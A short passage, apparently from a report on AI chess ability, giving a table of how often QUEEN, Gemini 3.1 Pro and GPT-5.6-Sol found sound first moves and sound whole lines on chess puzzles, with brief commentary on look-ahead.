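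The puzzle results also suggest that QUEEN is better at choosing moves than at looking ahead. The researchers checked whether each model's first move was sound and whether its whole predicted line avoided serious mistakes.

| Model | First move sound | Whole line sound | Line sound when the first move was |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
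| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

QUEEN found the most good first moves, but after a good first move it was more likely than the other two models to make a mistake later in the line. The lines may differ in length, and a longer line offers more chances for a mistake. Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol predicted a sound line in about two-thirds of the puzzles without a built-in chess engine. So at least some general-purpose models of 2026 can work out several plies of good play in sharp positions. Nobody seems to have tested whether they choose their moves because of those lines.
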